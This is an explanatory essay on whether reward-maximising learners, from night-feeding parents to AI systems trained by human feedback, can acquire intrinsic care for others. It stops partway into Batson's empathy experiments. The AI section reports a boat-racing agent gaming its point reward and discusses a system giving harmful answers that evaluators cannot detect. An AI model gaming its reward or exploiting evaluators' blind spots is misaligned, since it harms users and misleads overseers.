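# Whether Reward-Maximising Learners Can Acquire Intrinsically Costly Care for Others

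## Reward-based learning and the example of parental care

Newborn infants need feeding through the night, and a parent who gets up to do it gives up sleep and comfort for someone else's sake. How hard this is varies a good deal from parent to parent. *Sleep pattern gender differences and fragmentation in postpartum parents of twins* covers a hard case. One month after the birth, the 75 mothers with motion-sensor recordings slept about seven hours in every twenty-four, but on weekdays their night sleep came in stretches of two hours on average. Creti, Libman and colleagues (2017), in *Sleep in the Postpartum*, followed 37 healthy first-time mothers, who at two months reported six hours of sleep a night and frequent wakings, but very little fatigue or daytime sleepiness. Hughes Spence, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Tired but wired*, interviewed fourteen first-time parents in Ireland and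 found four themes, one of which was struggles with wellbeing.

Parents lose sleep to feed a baby at night, and most would say they get up because the baby is hungry. Animals, people and many AI systems learn partly from reward, which means they come to repeat what has turned out well for them. It is not obvious how learning this way could give them a motive to look after someone else even when doing so leaves them worse off. There are three possible answers.

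1. Parents learn to care from self-regarding reward. Everything that rewards them concerns their own state (food, warmth, quiet, rest, praise), and they come to look after the infant because doing so has brought them these things.
2. Parents learn to care from a reward function that already responds to others. The infant's distress is bad for the parent, or its contentment good, before any learning has linked it to food or rest. Learning then works out what to do about it.
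3. Care comes built in by some route other than reward. The parent responds to the cry although no reward ever trained the response, roughly as a hand draws back from a hot stove.

One parent could fit all of these at once. She might turn towards her baby's cry by reflex, find the crying hard to bear from the first night, and learn over the following weeks which way of holding him settles him.

### How a learner uses reward

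Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error from reward. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) traces the field's simplest methods to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1911 "law of effect", which states that the tendency to repeat an action grows stronger if the action leads to a satisfactory state of affairs.

The theory describes a learner that moves from one *state* to another by taking *actions*. A state is the learner's situation at a given moment. For a parent, one state might be lying in bed at three in the morning while the baby cries, and the available actions include getting up, waiting and waking the other parent. After each action the learner receives a *reward signal*, a number that the learning process uses to strengthen or weaken the tendency to repeat that action. The *reward function* determines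 how much reward each event produces. The learner's *policy* is its learned rule for choosing actions, and learning adjusts the policy to increase total reward.

Most methods also have the learner build a *value function*, its estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. An action can have a high value even if its immediate reward is negative. Leaving a warm bed, for example, is unpleasant at first but can lead to more reward later.

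A short formula shows how experience changes such an estimate:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the current estimate, r is the reward just received, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. The difference r − V is the *reward prediction error*, which is the reward received minus the reward expected.

The numbers in this example of a night feed are invented. The relief when the crying stops adds 6 to the reward, and the cold and lost sleep subtract 2, so each feed brings a reward of 4. The parent initially expects no reward (V = 0), and the learning rate α is 0.5.

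- After the first feed the prediction error is 4 − 0 = 4, and the new estimate is 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.
- After the second feed the prediction error is 4 − 2 = 2, and the new estimate is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.

Each further feed halves the error, and the estimate approaches 4. If feeding stopped bringing relief and only the cost of 2 remained, the same formula would lower the estimate from 3 to 0.5 after a single night. Psychologists call the fading of a learned response after its reward stops *extinction*.

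This version of the formula suits a reward that arrives straight after the action. When reward comes later, the usual methods replace r with r + γV′, where V′ is the estimated value of the next state and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. Value then spreads backwards from the quiet baby to the warmed bottle to the first step out of bed.

The arithmetic is the same whatever the 6 stands for. People who think that care grows out of self-regarding reward will say it stands for quiet and the prospect of sleep, while those who think that the reward function already responds to others will say at least part of it stands for the infant no longer being hungry. The two views disagree about the reward function, but the estimate climbs from 0 to 2 to 3 under both, so a record of the parent getting up more and more readily fits either one.

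Every reward signal arises inside the animal that learns from it, so the fact that a parent's does too doesn't show that she acts for her own benefit. Barto warns against taking the "agent" of the theory for a whole animal. The agent corresponds to the component that learns from reward, and the signal comes from another part of the same nervous system. Food and smiles are objects and events in the world, while the reward signal is what the brain produces in response to them. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, add that the signal draws on information from both inside and outside the body. How rewarding food is depends on how full the animal is, and a monkey's interest in a mechanical puzzle depends on the puzzle. To be useful, the term "self-regarding" has to describe the events a reward function responds to, not where the signal arises.

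### Habit and planning

A learner can apply the update formula without understanding anything about the world, by storing a number for each action and raising or lowering it. Researchers call this *model-free* learning. A *model-based* learner also has a model of its surroundings. It uses this model to predict each action's outcome and the reward that would follow, and plans by comparing these predictions.

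A 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson illustrates the difference. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, with the lever out of reach, they let some of the rats eat pellets and afterwards injected them with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. When the lever came back, it no longer delivered pellets, and these rats pressed it less than the others from the start, even though they had never felt sick after pressing it. The widely accepted explanation, which some psychologists dispute, is that the rats combined their knowledge that the lever brings pellets with their knowledge that pellets are now bad. A year later, Adams found that rats trained with 500 rewarded presses instead of 100 kept pressing after the pellets had lost their appeal, as one would expect of a habit.

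Parents plausibly act from both habit and planning. One parent, half asleep, reaches for the bottle at the first cry, although her partner fed the baby ten minutes ago. Another works out that the baby will wake hungry at four unless he eats now. A stored response to crying could not produce the second parent's action, because the baby is not crying. Planning therefore extends what a learner can do for others, but it does not explain why the learner should want to do it. A planner still has to rank the futures it imagines, and a standard model-based learner ranks them by predicted reward. A parent who foresees a hungry baby may want to prevent the hunger or to avoid the noise.

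### Evolution and learning within a life

Evolution very likely produced parental love, since parents who neglected their infants left fewer descendants. This is a common reply to the question, but it confuses natural selection with learning, which works on a different timescale. Natural selection acts over generations and shapes, among other things, the reward function an animal is born with, which the animal then uses to learn within its own life.

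Selection and learning also have different criteria. Selection favours whatever leads to surviving offspring, but animals cannot learn directly from their reproductive success because they cannot observe it as they go along. They learn from signals that tended to go with reproductive success among their ancestors, such as the taste of sugar. Feeding her baby doesn't show that a parent is pursuing the spread of her genes, just as enjoying a cake doesn't show that someone is trying to have more descendants.

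Natural selection could have led parents to feed their infants at night in several ways. It could have left parents with purely self-regarding rewards and given infants a piercing cry and an appealing smile, so that each new parent learns that looking after the baby is rewarding. It could have given parents a reward function that responds to how the infant is doing. Or it could have produced a response to crying that needs no reward at all, since Barto notes that animals have innate mechanisms that trigger fixed patterns of behaviour without learning. In each case the infant gets fed and evolution produced the care, so the reply that evolution produced it is compatible with all three candidate answers and does not show which is correct.

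A computer simulation can separate some of these possibilities. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes one in which two agents each had to keep their internal condition within safe limits to survive. Agents that could observe their partner's condition, but whose own condition was not tied to it, showed no care, so knowing about another's need was evidently not enough in this simulation. How strongly this counts against self-regarding reward depends on whether helping could ever have benefited the helper, since nobody expects a self-regarding learner to acquire a habit that only reduces its own reward.

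Psychologists have had a similar dispute about curiosity. In his drive theory, the mid-twentieth-century American psychologist Clark Hull traced all motivation to a few bodily needs, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Anything else becomes motivating by association. For example, a neutral event that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding in itself, as a *secondary* reward that depends on the *primary* reward of food. On this view, an animal explores because exploring has led to food or safety in the past.

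Singh and colleagues recount why most psychologists gave up the view that exploring is a secondary reward, which animals learn to want through its association with primary rewards such as food. Hungry rats will under some conditions explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Two other findings are stronger evidence because they concern what an individual could have learned. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with relief from hunger. Exploring also stays appealing without further pairing with food, whereas a secondary reward loses its appeal unless the primary reward keeps following it. Singh and colleagues conclude that exploring is a primary reward, and so the motive to explore is built in. The dispute was about whether each animal had learned to want to explore, not whether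 exploring helps animals survive, which nobody involved doubted.

Both tests can be applied to care, but the timing test works badly for parents, because a first-time parent of thirty has had three decades in which kindness to others brought praise and company. It works better for small children. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes experiments in which the psychologist Felix Warneken found that eighteen-month-olds would, without being asked, help an adult who was trying to reach an object or open a door with full hands. Christian takes the ability and the urge to help to be more or less hardwired. However, eighteen months is still a long time for a child whose parents respond with delight whenever it helps, and newborns can't be tested this way because they can't perform such tasks. The other test, which asks whether the motive survives once the rewards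 that might have taught it have stopped, can be used at any age.

### Why it matters for AI

Developers use reward to train the AI systems that millions of people now talk to. Christian explains the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to build a second model that scores any answer, and the score is the reward for training the chat system. Researchers in the 2017 project that established the technique taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using a few hundred comparisons between video clips, about an hour's work.

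Rewarding a system for answers that people like is close to rewarding it for helping them, but people can like answers that don't help them. Christian describes a system that OpenAI researchers trained to play a boat-racing game, using the game's points as its reward. It left the course and circled in a harbour where items worth points kept reappearing. Similarly, when the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, she began to force water on him. Christian observes that in a family it is the carer who sets up such rewards, as a short-term tactic, and he denies that they are the foundation of care. These anecdotes involve badly chosen rewards, so they don't settle whether a learner whose rewards track another's welfare more closely, and for longer, might come to care about that welfare.

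*how evolution succeeds and fails at value alignment*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, takes maternal love as its model for AI. It argues that an AI that loved all humans as most mothers love their children might still do things nobody anticipated, but would be far better than one that cared little about them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has also called for AI that cares about people more than about itself. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) responds with a design for care that is "learned in origin and instinct-like only in function". Under this design, once training had established the care, the system could no longer trade it away for reward.

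It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether training by reward can make a system care about others. As long as helpful answers earn the reward, a system that cares about the person asking and one that only seeks a high score have reason to give the same answer. They would have reason to answer differently when a harmful answer scores well because the people judging it cannot see the harm.

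## What it means to care for another at a cost to oneself

Two parents get up at three in the morning to feed their crying babies. One wants her baby to have enough to eat. The other wants quiet, and would stay in bed if he couldn't hear the crying. Their actions may be identical, but because they ultimately want different things, only the first acts out of care for the baby.

### Desires for means and desires for ends

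An *instrumental desire* is a desire for something as a means to something else, while an *intrinsic desire* is for something as an end. (Many philosophers say "ultimate desire", and AI alignment researchers say "terminal value".) In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, a person wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street. Together, the desire and the belief cause an instrumental desire to go to Main Street, which she would presumably drop if she learned that the bar had closed. Reasoning of this kind has to start from an intrinsic desire, one that she did not reach by working out how to get something else.

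*Psychological altruism* is the view that some of people's intrinsic desires are for the welfare of others, while *psychological egoism* is the view that all of them are for people's own welfare. Both views could be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a madman who wants chimpanzees to hold a tea party in a cathedral. He might even arrange it in his will, so that he could never enjoy it. His desire isn't for anyone's welfare, and neither is the much more common desire to do one's duty. So evidence that a parent isn't motivated by her own welfare is not by itself evidence that she wants her child to do well.

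A common objection is that the parent still acts on her own desire and gets satisfaction when it is fulfilled. In *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, Moran (2025) replies that whose desire it is doesn't determine what the desire is for. Every desire belongs to somebody, just as every reward signal arises inside some learner, but the desire's object is a separate question. Moran also distinguishes two senses of "satisfaction". A person is satisfied when she feels pleased, while a desire is satisfied when what it is for happens. Suppose a father wants his daughter to get home safely. If she does but her phone is dead, his desire is satisfied, yet he lies awake worrying. If she has had an accident and a friend tells him she is fine, he sleeps well although his desire is not satisfied.

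### Other meanings of altruism

Biologists define "altruism" differently, by its effects on fitness, which is roughly the number of descendants an organism will have. An organism behaves altruistically if it lowers its own fitness and raises the fitness of others. A worker bee that forages for the colony instead of breeding fits this definition whether or not bees want anything. A mother who feeds her own baby usually doesn't, even if her baby's good is all she wants, because a surviving baby adds to her descendants.

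Social scientists often define altruism only by what people do or prefer. In a 2013 review, Clavien and Chapuisat distinguished two such definitions. An act is *behaviourally* altruistic if it benefits someone else at a cost the agent has no foreseeable way of recovering. It is altruistic by *preference* if it comes from a preference, possibly instrumental, for improving others' welfare at some cost to oneself. Ramsey describes a looser use that counts any act that helps someone, even if it costs the agent nothing. He thinks Warneken's work with toddlers relies on this use. If so, an eighteen-month-old who helps an adult through a door counts as an altruist regardless of why he did it.

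Piccinini and Schulz argued in 2019 that how a desire arose matters too. They call an intrinsic desire for another's welfare "classical" altruism if it arose by accident or from a mechanism that evolved because it benefited others. They call it "non-classical" if it came from a mechanism that evolved only because it benefited its owner, and their main example is learning from reward. On their account, a parent who learned from reward to want her child's welfare for its own sake would be a non-classical altruist, but still an altruist. The psychologist William James compared the cause of a desire to the coal on a steamship, which the ship burns on every voyage although burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. A definition of care should also allow for care learned from reward, because excluding it would settle by definition whether reward can teach care.

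### Four currencies of cost

A person can help someone purely for that person's sake without losing anything. For example, a man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket might ring the box office so that someone else can have the seat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, which contains this example, distinguishes two uses of the word. An act is altruistic in the *weak* sense if the good it does someone else is at least part of the motive. It is altruistic in the *strong* sense if the agent expects to lose some well-being by doing it.

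Whether a parent loses by a night feed depends on what one counts.

| Currency | What it counts | A typical night feed |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive fitness | Descendants, roughly | A gain, since the baby is likelier to survive |
| Resources | Calories, sleep, time, money | A loss |
| Pleasure | How good or bad the parent's own experience is | A loss, if cold and tiredness outweigh relief and gladness |
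| Expected total reward | All the reward an action will bring, now and later, as the learner estimates it | A gain or a loss, depending on the reward function |

Caring for another can be costly by one measure and beneficial by another. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, points out that a mammal mother loses the calories that go into her milk, but her reproductive success depends on her young surviving. Pleasure and reward can probably also vary separately. Kent Berridge and colleagues found in rats that wanting something is separable from liking it.

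A perfect maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected total reward, so it never knowingly gives up expected reward to care for another. If a learner fed a baby although it expected more reward from staying in bed, it would not be a perfect maximiser. A perfect maximiser can still accept less reward now for more later, and it can be wrong about what an action will bring. Real learners also try actions to see what happens. But if caring for another has a cost that a perfect maximiser can foresee, that cost must be in fitness, resources or pleasure.

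This follows from the definition of a perfect maximiser and doesn't settle whether one would be selfish. Suppose that a night feed reduces a parent's comfort by 3 units and increases her child's good by 5 units, and that staying in bed changes neither. Let her reward be the change in her own comfort plus w times the change in the child's good, where w is the weight given to the child's good.

- With w = 1, the feed is worth −3 + 1 × 5 = 2. Staying in bed is worth 0, so she gets up. She is 3 units worse off in comfort and 2 units better off in expected reward.
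- With w = 0, the feed is worth −3 and she stays in bed.
- With w = 0.5, the feed is worth −3 + 2.5 = −0.5. She stays in bed, although the child's good does count for something with her.

A parent gets up to feed her child whenever w is above 0.6. If w = 1, she gives up no expected reward by doing so and would have lost 2 units by refusing. Calling those 2 units her self-interest would make the term meaningless. A discussion of egoism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point. If self-interest just means satisfying whatever preferences one has, then practically every intentional act is self-interested, including a soldier's throwing himself on a grenade to save others.

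*Costly care* is best defined as an intrinsic desire for another's welfare that moves the agent even when acting on it makes the agent's own experience worse. Defining the cost as a loss of fitness would exclude most devoted parents, because they gain fitness by caring for their children. Defining it as a loss of resources would include a father who tends his child only because he wants quiet, since he gives up as much sleep as any other parent. Defining it as a loss of expected reward would rule out every perfect maximiser in advance, however it treated its child.

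The words "even when" matter because many parents enjoy feeding their babies. In *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, LaFollette (1988) warns against confusing a motive with a foreseen result. A woman who cooks a special meal to make her husband happy knows she will enjoy his pleasure, but this doesn't make her enjoyment the reason she cooks. Similarly, a parent who enjoys feeding her baby on most nights can still care in the costly sense, provided she would also get up on nights when she expects only discomfort.

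### The deception test

The formula above is ambiguous. A parent's brain cannot detect the child's good directly. It responds to signs of that good, such as a full bottle and a sleeping face, which can be misleading.

Suppose someone offers the parent a pill. If she takes it, she will sleep through the night, believe the child is well and feel content. The child will go hungry and come to harm, and she will never find out. She knows all this when she decides whether to take it.

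Suppose the harm to the child is 5 units and the pill makes the parent believe that he has gained 5. Measured by what actually happens to the child, the pill is worth 0 − 5 = −5 and the ordinary feed is worth 2. Measured by the parent's reward signal, which depends on what she believes, the pill is worth 0 + 5 = 5 and the feed is still worth 2. The two measures agree on an ordinary night, but when the pill is on offer, a parent who ranks futures by what happens to the child refuses it, while one who ranks them by the signal takes it. A reward optimiser, an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without the task done to getting the task done without the reward, would also take it. A parent who refuses gives up 3 units of signal, so she isn't a perfect maximiser of the signal.

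Refusal is good evidence that the parent wants something besides her own later contentment, since the pill would bring her more of it than the feed would. It is weaker evidence that she wants the child's welfare. She might refuse because she thinks it wrong to abandon a child, or because she hates the idea of living under an illusion. She might fear punishment from God, whom the pill would not deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about experiments on helping in which the researchers promised secrecy, because many people believe that a god sees what they do in private. Or she might find the thought of what she would be doing to her child so horrible at the moment of choosing that she refuses the pill to escape that feeling, whatever the pill would do for her later.

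Offering her other pills can narrow down her reason for refusing. If she would also refuse a pill that deceived her but left the child well, she may be refusing partly because she dislikes being deceived. If she would accept that pill and refuse only the harmful one, her choice depends on what happens to the child, although she could still be acting from a sense of duty.

People may also prefer what they already have. Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, the best-known thought experiment of this kind, would give anyone who plugged in whatever experiences they liked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* lists status quo bias and failures of imagination among the reasons to doubt what people's refusals show. One could reverse the parent's case by telling her she has been on the pill for a year and asking whether she wants to stop.

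Even an unambiguous refusal to take the pill would not show how she came to care, since she could have been born with the concern or learned it from reward. Taking the pill would not prove that she doesn't care about the child either, because an exhausted parent might want her child to be well but want relief more.

Nobody could run this test on real families, but a 2009 experiment by Stocks and colleagues comes fairly close. They varied how easily participants expected to forget a suffering person. Those who felt empathy tended to help even when they expected to forget the person fairly easily, which is hard to explain if they were helping only to spare themselves troubling thoughts. However, forgetting someone is milder than falsely believing that she is well, and the participants were not deciding about their own children.

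### Hard cases

A father who gets up only to stop his baby's crying does not care in the costly sense. LaFollette identifies such people by asking whether they would give up helping if they could get the same satisfaction another way. Someone who wanted to help would not. This father is pursuing his own interest, so he would gladly use earplugs instead, and he would certainly take a pill that gave him the same satisfaction.

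Abraham Lincoln supposedly claimed to be like this father. He had been arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. When challenged, he replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the old sow worrying over them. But it would be odd for a sow's distress to trouble him if he didn't care what happened to pigs. His discomfort may have been a sign that he already cared. If so, peace of mind was a result of helping rather than his reason for it, and his explanation was wrong. The story alone doesn't show which explanation is right. It would help to know whether he would have taken the pill, which would have given him peace of mind but left the piglets in the water.

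Guilt raises the same problem. A mother who gets up because she would otherwise feel guilty seems to be looking after herself, and if avoiding guilt is all she wants, she will take the pill. But people usually feel guilty only about things they think are wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about the soldier, guilt may presuppose a desire to do what one thinks is right. That desire isn't self-interested, but it isn't a desire for the child's welfare either. Someone who returns a borrowed book on time only because he promised to is acting morally but not altruistically. If the guilty mother is like him, she has a conscience but lacks costly care. Most parents probably have both.

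Habits are harder to judge from the outside. Gęsiarz and Crockett argue that some helping is habitual and continues even when a reward is no longer available. For example, a father who has got up at three every night for months may walk to the cot when the baby is at its grandmother's. He may be acting without any intrinsic desire, either for the baby or for himself. He may even be giving up expected reward, which a perfect maximiser never knowingly does, because he isn't working out what his action will bring.

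Continuing to help after the rewards have stopped does not by itself show care. Adams's overtrained rats also kept pressing a lever, but that does not mean they cared about it. A better test is to change what the other needs. If a baby needs a doctor, for example, the habit of feeding it gives the parent no reason to call one.

The soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save a comrade loses more than any of these parents. He gives up all his resources and all his future pleasure, and probably fitness too unless the comrade is a relative. An egoist can reply that the soldier could not have lived with the guilt. Suppose the rest of his life would bring him 50 units of pleasure. If guilt would take away 60, living would be worth −10 to him and dying 0, so he would be better off dying. If guilt would take away only 40, living would be worth 10 and the egoist's explanation would fail. The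 explanation may fit some soldiers, but there is no reason to think it fits them all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a soldier who came to want to save others only because doing so once served his own welfare still wants to save them. He would count as a case of costly care. A soldier who acted because of drill or a sense of duty would not, and it may be impossible to tell the two apart from a single split-second act. Slower cases are clearer in one respect. A dying man who sets money aside so that his small children will prosper as adults knows that he won't be there to enjoy it, and if he needs the money himself, he also gives up something he needs now.

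### Gopnik's account of care

Gopnik thinks the usual picture of people trading off their interests against each other's doesn't fit care at all. On her account, someone who cares for another is no longer a single agent with a single set of interests to bargain with. The carer's self has expanded to give priority to the other person's values and interests. Gopnik similarly writes in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that a carer extends her own interests to include those of the person she cares for.

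If the child's interests are now the mother's own, feeding him could seem to be no longer a cost to her, since she is looking after herself, much as a woman of thirty does when she saves for her old age. The psychologist Melvin Lerner took a similar view of sympathy in general. He thought that when we feel for a victim, we are really reacting to the thought of ourselves in the same situation.

The comparison with saving fails because the woman of thirty is the same person as the woman of seventy, but the mother and her baby are different people. Some psychologists have claimed that people who feel close to someone lose track of the boundary between themselves and that person, but their measures don't establish this. In one influential study, Cialdini and colleagues asked people to represent a relationship by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to rate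 how far they would use the word "we" to describe it. A mother could choose the pair that overlapped most and still know whether she or her baby was hungry.

Gopnik's own account also separates the desire to help from the cost of helping. She writes that caring means recognising "the difference, even the conflict" between one's own goals and the other person's, and still helping them get what they need. On this account, the mother also comes to want her baby's welfare for its own sake, but she still loses calories through the milk and 3 units of comfort through the feed.

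Gopnik denies, however, that caring is just adding another's goals to one's own utilities, which is more or less what the formula with w does. It isn't obvious how much this rules out. A parent who puts her child first could have a w well above 1, and the formula's two separate terms represent the conflict between them. But the formula doesn't specify who decides what is good for the child. Gopnik argues that carers also have to respect the independence of the people they look after, and that a good teacher helps a student form desires that may be very different from the teacher's own. A fixed scale for the child's good, set by the parent, would not account for this.

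The formula also treats w as given, whereas Gopnik thinks that looking after someone makes the carer love them more: "we love them because we care for them." In other animals, adults that care for young that aren't their own undergo the same bodily changes as biological mothers. Human fathers and grandparents undergo similar changes when they actively look after babies, and these changes seem to influence whether they continue. In the example, a father might start with a w of 0.5 and get up the first few times because his wife has asked him to. Some weeks later, his w might have passed 0.6, and he would get up without being asked, bearing the same 3 units of discomfort for the baby's sake instead of his wife's.

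## Whether parents care only for their own pleasure or relief

A father who does every night feed unprompted might still be doing it for the warm feeling he gets when the baby settles. *Psychological hedonists* think he must be doing it either for his own pleasure or to escape some discomfort of his own. In their view, people intrinsically desire only their own pleasure and the absence of their own pain, so whatever a parent wants for a child is a means to feeling better. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham opened a 1789 book with "Nature has placed mankind under the governance of two sovereign masters", meaning pain and pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* treats psychological hedonism as an empirical claim about what moves people, separate from the ethical claim that only pleasure has value, which Bentham also made.

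Hedonism is a narrow form of psychological egoism, since other forms allow intrinsic desires for wealth, power or survival. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, considers hedonism the most plausible form, because it is hard to see why anyone would want power or wealth unless having them felt good.

Hedonists can accept that parents are born with a reward function that responds to their children. A baby's smile might delight its mother on the first day, before it has brought her anything else, and she might then seek out smiles only for the delight. So an inborn response to the child's welfare doesn't guarantee that the parent wants that welfare for its own sake.

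### Butler's objection

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Joseph Butler, an English bishop whose *Fifteen Sermons* appeared in 1726. Butler argued that desire comes before pleasure. People want particular things, such as food or company, and enjoy getting them because they wanted them. In a modern example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who benefits from playing hockey must first have wanted to play hockey for its own sake.

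Suppose a boy's fever breaks and his mother is overjoyed. If she had not cared whether he recovered, the news would not have made her happy. Her joy depends on a desire for his recovery, so by Butler's argument that desire cannot simply be a desire for the joy.

This refutes one bad argument for hedonism, that because parents enjoy their children's good, they pursue it for the enjoyment. It doesn't refute hedonism, because some pleasures don't depend on an earlier desire. A stranger's joke can amuse someone who wasn't hoping to hear one, and a baby's first smile could please its mother in the same way.

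A desire can also come before a pleasure and still aim at it. The mother may remember her relief when her son's last fever broke, and want him to recover so that she can feel that relief again. Her desire for his recovery comes before her relief, as Butler requires, but she wants his recovery as a means to that relief.

Even when someone's joy depends on an intrinsic desire, that desire may not be kind. Butler himself pointed out that people who want revenge want somebody else to suffer, which is not a desire for anyone's welfare. A father may be delighted that his daughter won a race because he wanted the neighbours' daughter to lose.

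Most philosophers reject psychological egoism, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this largely to Butler. But his objection does not rule out hedonism, so other evidence is needed to tell whether hedonism is true.

### Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument

Natural selection could have produced parental care whether parents wanted their children's welfare or only their own pleasure. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that a desire for the child's welfare would have been better at producing that care. *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (Stich, 2006) examines their five-step argument.

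1. Human parents give their children a great deal of help for a very long time, and natural selection is part of the reason.
2. Parents give this help because of their desires, and they typically want their children to do well.
3. A parent might want this as an end, as a means to pleasure, or as both.
4. Which of these motives evolved depends on availability (whether the motive arose among our ancestors at all), reliability (how dependably it gets children looked after) and energetic efficiency (what it costs the body to build and run).
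5. A parent who wants the child's welfare as an end does as well on availability and efficiency as one who wants only pleasure, and better on reliability.

Sober and Wilson conclude that natural selection is "unlikely to have given us purely egoistic motives", though they call their case provisional. They argue against hedonism in particular because they think it is the hardest form of egoism to refute. They favour the view that parents are moved both by the pleasure of helping and by a desire for the child to do well.

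| | Parent who wants only pleasure | Parent who also wants the child to do well |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Needs beliefs and desires | Needs beliefs and desires |
| Reliability | Helps only while helping seems to pay in pleasure or relief | Has a reason to help even when it doesn't seem to pay |
| Energetic efficiency | Runs one motive | Runs two, using the same mental machinery |

The claim about availability is fairly safe. A parent who helps her child for pleasure needs some idea of how the child is doing, or she wouldn't know when to help. A parent who wants the child's welfare needs the same idea, so this requirement doesn't show that her desire takes a more sophisticated mind than wanting pleasure.

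Sober and Wilson argue that the two parents are equally efficient because they use the same machinery and differ only in what their desires are about. Garson's example is that representing "you eat ice cream" should take no more energy than representing "I eat ice cream". The argument works best for a parent who has swapped one desire for another. Stich finds a weakness in the case of a parent with both motives, who has something extra to maintain.

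Sober and Wilson point out that two motives are more reliable than one, just as a spacecraft is more reliable with backup systems. Suppose, for illustration, that each motive alone would get a parent up for a crying child on 90% of nights. If the two fail independently, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of nights, and the parent gets up on 99%. The gain shrinks if they tend to fail together, as they would if the parent slept through the crying. Stich agrees that backups improve reliability but replies that they almost always have drawbacks, and that natural selection often doesn't produce them. People have only one heart, for example. Sober and Wilson don't show that the benefit of a second motive would outweigh its drawbacks.

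Two of Sober and Wilson's other arguments concern the feelings of a parent who wants only pleasure. She will help only if believing that her child is in trouble makes her feel bad, and sometimes it won't. Her feelings must also be strong enough that seeing her child do well pleases her more than chocolate ice cream does, and they think arranging this would take some "tricky engineering".

Stich answers both points with the example of fear. Natural selection could have given animals an intrinsic desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger. Instead it produced fear, which depends on the same kind of link between belief and feeling. It also got the strength of different fears roughly right, since people fear a tiger on the path more than they fear stubbing a toe as they run. The philosopher Edouard Machery added that a parent who wants the child's welfare as an end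 also has other desires, so evolution would have had to adjust the strength of that desire too.

Stich takes Sober and Wilson's remaining argument more seriously. A parent who helps only for pleasure has to believe that helping will make her feel better, or that not helping will make her feel worse. Suppose she spends a week walking a colicky baby and feels no better for it. If she learns from experience, her belief will weaken and she will be less inclined to help next time. A parent who wants the baby's welfare as an end doesn't need the belief, so losing it wouldn't stop her from helping.

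Stich notes that whether the tired parent goes on believing that helping brings relief depends on how she explains her bad week. If she decides that walking was the wrong remedy, she may keep the belief and try another remedy. Still, he agrees that any ordinary belief can be lost through misleading evidence or a bad theory. If parental care depended on such a belief, it would be easy to disrupt.

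He answers that the belief may be what he calls *sub-doxastic*, a belief-like state that evidence barely affects and that people usually can't find by introspection. On Noam Chomsky's theory of language, the rules of grammar in a speaker's head are like this, so a speaker can hold mistaken opinions about grammar without speaking any differently. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke have argued that some of young children's assumptions about physical objects also persist after the children learn more accurate theories. If a parent's belief that helping brings relief were this fixed, a week of colic would not weaken it, and she would be as reliable as a parent who wanted the baby's welfare as an end. She might even refuse the pill in the deception test, because nothing could convince her that she would feel content.

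Garson thinks this narrows the gap in reliability but does not close it. The parent Stich describes needs a desire for pleasure, a fixed conviction and a resulting desire to help, while the other parent needs only the desire to help. A mutation could damage any of the extra parts, and even a slight difference in fitness can matter over many generations.

This reply assumes that the parts are equally hard to evolve. Animals that already learned from pleasure and pain would have had much of what hedonism requires, and connecting a child's distress to those feelings might have been a smaller step than acquiring a new kind of desire. Evolution also doesn't always produce the best design. Garson grants this but still regards the argument as one line of evidence. He supports combining it with evidence from neuroscience and social psychology, citing the philosopher Armin Schulz, who reassessed Stich's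 challenges in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011).

Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson haven't ruled out that parents are hedonists, and he seems right. Their argument gives some reason to expect an intrinsic desire for children's welfare, but it rests on guesses about the disadvantages each design would have had for our ancestors. Experiments can examine living people's motives more directly.

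### Batson's experiments on empathy

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson spent decades testing the idea that people sometimes help others for the others' sake. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) presents his view as an alternative to that of La Rochefoucauld, who called the most disinterested love "but a kind of bargain". Batson's *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that feeling sympathy and compassion for someone in need produces an intrinsic desire for that person's welfare. He distinguished these feelings from *personal distress*, which is feeling upset or alarmed oneself.

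Researchers had good evidence that empathy makes people more likely to help, but this doesn't settle why they help. Watching someone suffer is unpleasant, and people who feel more empathy may just have more distress to relieve. Batson addressed this problem by giving people a way to relieve their distress without helping.

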